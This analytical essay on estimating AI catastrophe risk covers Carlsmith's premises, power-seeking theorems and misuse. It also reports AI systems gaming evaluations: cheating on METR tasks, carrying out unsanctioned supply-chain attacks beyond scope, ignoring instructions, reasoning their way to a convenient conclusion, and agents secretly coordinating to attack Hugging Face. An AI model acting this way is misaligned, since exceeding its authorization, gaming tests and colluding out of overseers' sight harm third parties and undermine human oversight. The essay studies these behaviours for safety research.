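There is some reason to expect the first pattern. If nobody can read models' reasoning, developers will find it harder to train out misalignment, and monitors will find it harder to stop a misaligned model from doing damage. The readability of a model's reasoning would then move both factors in the same direction.

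You can still multiply the chance of misalignment by the expected harm if you estimate that harm *given that the system is misaligned*. Misalignment is ten times as likely in the bad world, so if the system is misaligned, the odds are 10 to 1 that you are in that world, and the expected harm is 46.4%. Multiplying that by the 11% chance of misalignment gives 5.1% again.

### Carlsmith's six premises

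*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a longer chain of this kind. It splits the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean abilities such as planning and learning, and explicitly sets aside broader notions such as "optimization power".

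| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
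| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the answer to 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Small changes compound quickly across this many premises. Lowering each one by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%.

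He also worried about the method. People may not properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. In the example of the two worlds, this is the mistake of using 30% instead of 46.4%, which makes the risk look too low. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the final estimate. Ten extra premises at 95% each would cut any estimate by 40%.

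As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. The check is weak, as he conceded, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. The total is also a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false.

Carlsmith's 5% and Redwood's 25% can be compatible because they estimate different things. Carlsmith's figure includes a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems by 2070. If we assume they can be built by then, his figure rises to 7.9%, which is closer to an estimate at a given level of capability. But it still allows for people's efforts to align AI and respond to early disasters, whereas Redwood's estimates leave out focused countermeasures and count harms short of takeover. Carlsmith also treats capability as a threshold that AI either passes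 or doesn't, so his chain of premises doesn't show how risk changes above it.

### When seizing power would pay

In a later essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had previously left the incentive to seek power too vague, and set out conditions that an AI must meet before it would "go rogue". Some concern agency, such as that the AI's plans drive its behaviour, that it sticks to them, and that it understands the world well enough to see how power would help. Others concern motivation, such as that the AI cares about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stealing computing power but not have time to do it.

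He expects developers to build AIs that meet these conditions or come close. He is much less sure about the last condition, which is that going rogue has to be the AI's best option, all things considered. A simplified version is:

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I* > *N*

*p* is the chance of success, *S* and *F* are what success and failure would be worth to the AI, *I* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and *N* is the value of its best alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 100, *F* is 0, *I* is 10 and *N* is 60. The AI will then go rogue if its chance of success is above 70%. If it hated failure, so that *F* was −100, the threshold would rise to 85%.

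An AI whose chance of success rises from 50% to 80% would therefore switch from cooperating to going rogue, with no change in its motives. This complicates the product formula, because extra capability that increases *h* can also make the AI start working against its developers. The rate of misconduct in tests where the AI has very little to gain from it might be a poor predictor of how the AI behaves above the threshold.

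On the other hand, the inequality provides several ways to make AI safer without giving it perfect values. Developers can lower *p* with better security or raise *N* by making cooperation more attractive, and they can try to train the AI to have a stronger dislike of deceiving or harming people. Carlsmith compares this to how societies prevent crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it's wrong.

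Much of the older writing on AI risk assumed a superintelligence that could take over easily and by many routes. Such an AI would have little reason to worry about failing and could probably find a route it didn't mind taking, so even a slight preference for having taken over would be enough to motivate it. Carlsmith finds this scenario worryingly plausible if AI progress is very fast, but he points out that the first superintelligence would appear in a world full of slightly weaker AIs, some of them working on security. Its chance of success would depend on those AIs as well as on its own ability. However, people who rely on other AIs to keep it in check would be in danger if those AIs went rogue too.

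### What the theorems about power-seeking establish

Instrumental convergence would be a reason to expect a high *m* whatever goals an AI had. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third and strongest, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

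He argues that the mathematical theorems don't establish the strongest claim. Turner and colleagues, who defined power as an average over possible goals, considered an agent that can either shut down or enter a room that leads to other states. If any assignment of rewards to the states is shuffled in every possible way, more of the shuffled versions favour entering the room than shutting down, because the room gives the agent more states to choose from.

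Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, each devoted to something harmless such as counting sheep. By the same counting argument, most reward functions favour Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the first place. If it wouldn't, designers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

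Counting also does not account for the people who choose the rewards. Somebody deciding whether to help an old lady could instead insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour one of these alternatives, but that is no reason to expect a murder. In an earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent strips resources from regions of the universe it cares little about. Thorstad points out that the agent's designers could simply have made it care a lot about the region where humans live.

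He argues that the theorems give no strong direct support to the claim that AI will disempower humanity, but he doesn't try to prove that it won't. His criticism mostly doesn't apply to Redwood's reasons, because they rest on expectations about how companies will train and use AI, not on counting reward functions.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney defends a modest version of instrumental convergence. He models a position as the set of probability distributions over outcomes an agent could bring about from it, and draws the agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might roughly do, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

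Most real choices involve giving something up. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position an agent with unknown goals will prefer. He proved this with the eight uses of the town's plot. From one position, an agent can rule out any single use, leaving the other seven equally likely. From another, it can raise the chance of any single use to 30%, leaving the others at 10% each.

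Which position offers more power depends on the agent's goal. An agent that objects only to the dump prefers the first position, which rules out the dump, while the second leaves a 10% chance of it. An agent that wants only the park prefers the second, which gives it a 30% chance instead of 14%. A single number for power is therefore not enough to predict what an agent with unknown goals will seek.

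However, almost any goal would make an agent want near-absolute power if it had a good chance of getting it, unless it already expected to do very well without that power or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Near-absolute power here means being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can gain such power, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting behaviour. This agrees with Carlsmith's later analysis, and it suggests that an AI's strength relative to everyone else affects its behaviour as well as the damage it could do.

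Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open how hard alignment is. He also notes that one agent's power, in his sense, doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't defer.

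### Danger without misalignment

Most of these arguments are about whether AI will turn against people. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) confers, whether humans or rogue machines wield it. He doesn't deny that AI might go rogue, but he thinks that people who find this implausible wrongly dismiss the whole danger.

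His position adds a term to the product:

*R* = *m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × *u*

Here *u* is the harm that people would do with an aligned system. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *h* is 50% and *u* is 10%. Cutting the chance of misalignment from 20% to 2% reduces the first term by nine tenths, but the total risk falls only from 18% to about 11%. Nielsen also argues that alignment work makes superintelligence easier to sell, and so speeds up dangerous capabilities. If that doubled *u* to 20%, the total would be about 21%, higher than before the alignment work.

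Nielsen illustrates *u* with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and according to one historian the police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked. Safeguards inside a model may not prevent this, since researchers found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly released model much more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents.

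The objection he takes most seriously is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, use the police and intelligence services, and get help from superintelligent AI. He accepts that this will work well for a time, but doubts that institutions can keep up if capabilities arrive suddenly.

Of these views, Nielsen's is the most favourable to using power itself as the measure of risk. But risk also depends on how many people hold that power. A million users are far more likely than ten users of an equally powerful system to include somebody who causes a catastrophe.

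Nielsen doesn't offer a probability of his own. He compares the debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about warming because they believed different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and decades of observation and improvement followed before scientists agreed. He thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the toy-model stage, and that this stage may be harder to get past than it was in climate science, because a superintelligence could act in a decisive way that nobody can predict.

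## How capability and misconduct mix in tests of recent models

A better model of AI risk would first need separate measurements of how often a system misbehaves and how much harm it can do when it does, the two factors that are multiplied to estimate risk. Tests of real models tend to mix these factors because testers can score only what a model does, which depends on both its abilities and its tendency to misbehave.

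### A capability score that depends on conduct

In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR gives each model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

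Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended heavily on how it scored those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
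|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the four runs are excluded. The tasks are therefore longer than the model's time horizon, shorter than it or equal to it, depending on how cheating is counted.

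We don't know how many of those four tasks the model could have solved without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes it could have solved none of them, while counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes it would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. In Sol's case, leaving out such results also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

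METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do for an honest user, but it can distort measurements of risk. If two models are equally able, the one that cheats more gets the shorter time horizon. A regulator who set a limit on time horizons would then treat the worse-behaved model as safer.

Counting cheating as success is also misleading. Getting round a test takes skill that could be dangerous elsewhere. But finding the hidden answer to a 40-hour task might take only an hour's work, so the task's length doesn't measure how hard the cheating was.

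METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied. It also thought the exact wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats. Rewriting the instructions could therefore change a model's measured capability without changing the model.

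### What the Astra figures count

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into a similar problem when it tried to measure misconduct. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a model faces a hard cybersecurity challenge with a specified target. In each scenario, earlier attempts have failed and the internet connection appears to have been left on. The researchers recorded how often the model attacked outside software projects unrelated to the challenge. Everything was simulated, and OpenAI's filters against such activity were off.

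According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. A completion rate is a product:

completion rate = attempt rate × success rate

Astra's rate is 4.6 times Sol's, and the difference could come from how often each model attempts an attack or how often its attempts succeed. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs. Astra would then have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, so Astra would be more skilful but no worse behaved. If instead both had succeeded in 73% of their attempts, Astra would have tried in 40% of runs and Sol in about 9%, and the whole difference would be due to their conduct.

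The figures in Souly and colleagues' own report count the runs in which a model attempted the final stage of an attack, whether the simulated victim accepted or blocked it, so they are not quite completion rates. Counting attempts removes only some of the effect of skill, because a model had to get through several earlier stages first. Many runs ended because the model got stuck at one of these stages or ran out of budget. Souly and colleagues therefore treat the rates as lower bounds on what longer runs would show.

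Separate evidence indicates that Astra is much more skilful than Sol. In December 2026, AISI published results from a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Breaking into the network was the assigned task, so the results depend much less on whether a model respects limits. Sol failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The newer version was also faster, taking a median of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6 for the earlier one.

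Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution about this test. The network had no security staff to respond to an attack, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, skill very likely improved between Sol and Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a substantial improvement on all but the company's most difficult challenges, which neither of the models it compared could solve.

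Another experiment by Souly and colleagues tests conduct separately from capability. They took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Astra attempted the final stage in 26 of 50 runs (52%) without the sentence and in 4 of 49 (8%) with it. The sentence can't have made Astra less skilful, so the drop must reflect a change in what Astra was willing to do or what it thought the rules allowed.

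This suggests that much of the misconduct came from reading unclear rules generously, although the four remaining cases are harder to excuse. Astra's behaviour around permission was also mixed. In the same ten scenarios, it asked for approval of a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automatic reply always told Astra to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission.

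Testers could use the same method to separate the two factors more completely by running each scenario again with the outside project declared a legitimate target. If Astra then reached the final stage in, say, 60% of runs, its 29% rate without permission would imply that it was willing to attack about half the time.

### Two models that scored zero

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to this study, compared eight models on the same scenarios. It also examined the models' written reasoning to find out why, in some cases, they didn't go through with an attack. The OpenAI models in the table have names beginning with GPT, and the others are Anthropic's.

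| Model | Runs in which it attempted the final stage | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
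| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly failed to find a way to carry one out. In the risk product, Opus 5.5's zero comes from good conduct and GPT-5.5's from low capability, at least in these tests. If GPT-5.5 became more skilful and nothing else changed, its score would probably rise.

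Sol mostly stopped over scope or harm, so lack of skill is unlikely to fully explain its low rate, and Astra was probably both more willing to attack and better at it. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol looks more like a gain in skill. This evidence is only indicative, because many runs had mixed reasons for stopping and the reasons come from the models' own accounts.

Some of the rates are probably too low. When Mythos 5 stopped, it was mostly because of obstacles, and without them it might have attacked in well over 60% of runs. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it reached the text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, and it might have gone further with a higher limit.

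Astra's rate could be too high for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Sol wrote this in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%. A model that believes no real person is involved may attack more freely than it otherwise would. Souly and colleagues still found Astra's behaviour worrying, partly because Astra often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another.

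A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this suspicion in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models, whose misconduct rates fell close to zero, mentioned it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment rather than better recognition of the test. METR had expressed a related concern. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour, and said it might worry more about a successor with far fewer visible faults.

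At least some of this misconduct happens outside simulations. AISI wrote the scenarios after an incident in July 2026, when an ordinary cybersecurity test gave models access to the live internet. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took the other two.

Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the most serious of these runs in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on, adding up to 16 clarifications that its target was a real person with no part in the test. After about four clarifications, the model usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would be out of scope and do harm. But when left to continue the task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the summary had a section instructing it not to attack,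 it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Estimating the probability of misconduct from the model's answers would therefore have given a figure that was far too low.

### Do newer models behave worse?

The rate of attempted attacks rose with each of the three OpenAI models, but less serious misconduct shows no such trend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, used an automated monitor to look for attempts to break the rules of ordinary cybersecurity tests, and found them in every model. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Sol in 12.6%. The rates for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were 9.1% and 7.8%.

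These figures count attempts, so they depend less on skill than a success rate would. AISI found no clear relationship between these figures and capability, and concluded that a model's training matters a great deal. It also warned that the consequences could grow even if the rate stayed the same, since a more capable model may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

How often a model commits one kind of misconduct may not reliably predict how often it commits another. GPT-5.5 and Sol cheated about equally often in these tests, but only Sol attempted attacks on outside projects. Models' rankings for cheating also differ between testers. Sol cheated more than any other public model in METR's software tasks, but less than GPT-5.4 in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

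OpenAI says its alignment evaluations found Astra less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation covering 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

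So Astra had about half as many serious flags in one test but attempted more than four times as many attacks in the other. Both results can be right, because most of the 54,218 tasks presumably gave a model little reason to break the rules, whereas AISI designed its scenarios to be frustrating and to offer a tempting way out.

Which model would cause more incidents depends on how often situations like AISI's scenarios arise in actual use. A rough estimate can be made by treating every flag and every attempted attack as equally serious. On ordinary tasks, Sol produces about 7 more incidents than Astra per 10,000. In AISI's scenarios, Astra produces about 23 more than Sol per 100. Astra is therefore safer overall only if fewer than about 1 task in 320 resembles those scenarios. The true threshold is likely to be lower, because an attack on an outside project is probably worse than the average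 flag.

Nobody has published that share, and it will change as people give models longer and harder tasks. OpenAI seems to accept that its tests have this kind of limit. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its official account of the model's safety testing, it added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

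A misconduct rate would not show whether a failing model was pursuing a goal, even if the rate excluded skill completely. A system that strongly optimises for the wrong thing should fail in the same direction each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, tests for this by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its errors into *bias*, which remains when you average over the attempts, and *variance*, which changes from one attempt to the next. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "incoherence".

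The tests covered models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, software repairs and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser step by step.

The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models tended to fail more coherently on easy tasks, but not on hard ones, and in several settings they were less coherent than smaller models. In the small networks, increasing size reduced bias faster than variance, so the networks learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

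Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. If so, multiplying a model's failure rate by the harm a competent enemy could do would greatly overstate the risk. An AI takeover would require a long series of well-chosen actions, and the models' errors were least consistent on long tasks.

One problem with applying this measure to dangerous behaviour is that it is a share of the errors, so it can rise while a model improves. Suppose a model answers a two-way question correctly with probability *p*, and we score the errors by their squares. The bias part is (1 − *p*)² and the variance part is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to 1 − *p*. The incoherent share is the variance divided by this total, which is *p*. If the model improves from 10% to 90% correct, its incoherent share also rises from 10% to 90%,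 although its variance is 0.09 in both cases.

The same arithmetic makes any rare misconduct look incoherent. If a model attempts an attack in a fraction *r* of runs and the right behaviour is never to attack, the incoherent share is 1 − *r*. At Sol's rate of 7%, its failures would count as 93% incoherent, assuming for simplicity that every scenario carried the same risk. But an attack involves choosing a target and working towards it through several stages, so the danger in any one run depends on whether the model's actions in that run fit together. The measure doesn't capture this, because it only tracks whether the model does the same thing every time.

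Consistency isn't proof of a goal either. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question has probably just learned a mistake. It would be more informative if a model's mistakes all happened to serve some purpose.

Järviniemi and colleagues found something close to this in Mythos 5. When they asked the models whether the person under attack was real, the models often gave bad reasons for their answers, which the researchers sorted into 15 types. One was that the person's project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, though such files are common among human programmers. All 15 types supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, and so that the attack was acceptable, whereas random mistakes would also have supported the opposite conclusion.

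Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They describe their evidence as indirect, since they had no access to the details of the training. If they are right, Mythos 5 was optimising hard to complete the challenge it had been given and attacked the person because they were in the way, not because it was confused or hostile to people.

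## The Hugging Face attack and the optimisation power of many agents

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tests. In each test, an agent has to exploit a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a secret code, or flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. In less than a week, they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

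Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

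### An attack that earned no extra marks

Most of the agents' discussions were about tasks they had little hope of solving honestly. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board belonged to a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper that introduced the tasks, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent most of their later work looking for ways to fool that check.

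Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them and solutions for about 30%. An AI classified the agents' motives, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its work carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts differ only slightly, since a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

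OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed with the flags they had calculated days before. The attack did nothing for their test results, and by the ranking they were trying to climb, it added zero bits of optimisation power. As with the agent that burnt down the town hall to get its park, the damage shows up only in somebody else's ranking. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was clearly using a different ranking from the agents'. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

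### One agent, the group or the training

Scoring the attack requires deciding what the optimiser was. The best candidate for a single mastermind is an agent that took on the job of coordinating the others. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. But other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and this one seems to have lost interest when the attack turned up no connection to its test.

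The group is a stronger candidate. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) describes a swarm with its own identity, dialect and hierarchy. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI's technical report calls the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". Some agents ruined their own chances of success in order to get information for the rest. One had promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. It apparently went ahead after another agent told it that its own attempt was already worthless and that the result would help hundreds of others.

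These sacrifices are weaker evidence of a group goal than they first appear. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and several volunteers believed they had already lost their own chance to pass, so they had little to lose by helping. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment dropped out when it judged the risk to its own test too high. An agent that wanted to pass its own test and mildly preferred to help its peers would have behaved much the same way.

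Agents also hindered the group by interfering with each other's work and ignoring requests to pause. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Wijk told The Indian Express that the model was "very credulous".

OpenAI found that training reinforced cheating by probing the test's infrastructure, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Unauthorised communication also became more common. OpenAI thinks it began as a side effect of teaching agents to cooperate on shared tasks.

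An accident provides some evidence for this view. Agents had used an earlier message board for weeks before OpenAI unknowingly erased it in early July while repairing a system. Within a day of the new tests starting, agents in separate runs had built another. Since the old group was gone, the new one must have formed because of the model or its circumstances. By Flint's definition, which depends on whether a system returns to its target after a disturbance, the tendency to form a group was more robust than any particular group. However, training ranks outcomes by reward, and the attack earned none, so it is hard to describe the attack as a target of training.

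Each answer has its own baseline. For a single agent, the baseline is what the others would have done without it. For the group, it is what the same agents would have done alone, and for the training process, it is what a differently trained model would have done. These baselines also describe the effects of three remedies: switching off an agent, cutting the agents' communication and changing how OpenAI trains them.

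### From one agent's bits to a thousand's

As with the town's plots, bits add up only across separate tasks. If a thousand agents each get the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes in separate tasks, they score 10,000 bits in total. If they all work on one such task and get the best outcome, they score 10 bits in total.

The total depends on how the agents' work fits together, as well as on how many agents there are and how able they are. If a thousand agents divide up the search for a single task, each examining 1,024 different options, they cover about a million options, and finding the best is worth about 20 bits. But if the task has a thousand stages, and each agent picks the best of 1,024 ways to continue from where the last one stopped, the total is 10,000 bits again.

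As in the staged task, the agents in the attack kept building on each other's discoveries. For example, the agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same test and a much larger budget.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thought that human science gained much more from extra time than from extra scientists, and one explanation he considered was that the most important discoveries depend on earlier ones. He also thought that groups of people waste a lot of effort on communication. In 1999, Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best member could have alone, but Kasparov still won. (He was reading the team's discussions, which Yudkowsky conceded made the example much weaker.)

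Yudkowsky pointed out that a team of AIs could have copied one player's skill to all the others. OpenAI's agents could do some of this, because most of them were copies of one model and they exchanged thousands of files of notes and code. But they couldn't merge what they had learned, and the coordinating agent wrote that there were "too many duplicate efforts".

Even when agents have separate tasks, adding their scores can give a misleading total. Suppose a thousand agents each want their own coin to land heads and can raise the chance from 50% to 60%. About 600 succeed and score 1 bit each, for a total of 600 bits. But if the agents did nothing, about 500 coins would land heads anyway, for 500 bits. If you rank the results by the number of heads instead, the group scores 33 bits, because chance produces 600 or more heads only about once in 7 billion tries. Adding the scores counts luck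 as achievement and gives credit for which coins landed heads, which doesn't matter to the group.

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* corrects an error on a similar point. Early versions put a limit on the sum of several agents' growth rates, but two agents with the same perfect information can each grow at the full rate, which doubles the sum. The limit holds only if the agents pool their resources and information and so act as one, in which case an agent that knows nothing new adds nothing. In tests with small language models, running the same model twice provided no extra information, while pairing weaker models that made different mistakes added about 0.2 nats. The paper measures what agents know about the world, while optimisation power measures how improbable their results are, but with both measures you have to decide whether the agents are separate before adding up their scores.

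Agents with opposing goals may achieve nothing overall. If half of them lobby for the park and half for the dump, and neither side succeeds, the council holds its lottery and the group scores zero. The agents may still have done harm, such as burning down each other's offices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and co-authors, distinguishes this kind of conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to achieve it, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate when people don't want them to. The Hugging Face attack was mostly collusion, with some conflict and miscoordination. Measured in bits, successful collusion would score highest, while a catastrophic war between evenly matched AIs could score low.

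### An agent that nobody would miss

If we measure each agent in a group against a baseline without it, the sum can be lower or higher than the group's optimisation power. Suppose two agents both lobby for the park and either could have got it alone. Removing one agent would not change the outcome, so each adds zero bits, although together they exert 3. If the lobbying works only when both take part, each agent adds 3 bits and the sum is 6, although together they still exert only 3.

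Economists often divide credit using a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, which averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could have joined. The shares always add up to the group's total, and each agent gets 1.5 bits in both cases. But this hides the difference that matters most for safety, which is that switching off one agent prevents the result only in the second case.

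Much of what OpenAI's agents did resembled the first case. Two of them invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without copying each other. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started a smaller one earlier the same day. If either founder had been missing, the agents would probably have found another way to talk.

Other work needed more than one agent. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so even a very capable agent can never watch the scorer run. But it could leave behind a program that reported to the board, so that other agents could learn something about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues thought that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones on their own.

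Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the attack's main coordinators, probably because an outside process had shut them down. The attack then lost momentum. Nobody reran the attack with fewer agents, but this chance event came close to such a test. However, the agents had also learned little from Hugging Face about the scorer by then, so some might have given up anyway.

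### Shared and independent flaws

The number of misaligned agents can be as hard to interpret as their combined bits. Suppose a company deploys 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 1% chance of being misaligned. If the copies share a single flaw, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are misaligned and a 99% chance that none are. If each copy's flaws are independent of the others', about ten will be misaligned. The expected number is ten in both cases, but the risk depends on how many misaligned agents it takes to cause harm:

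| Misaligned agents needed | Chance with independent flaws | Chance with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 1% |
| 10 | 54% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1% |
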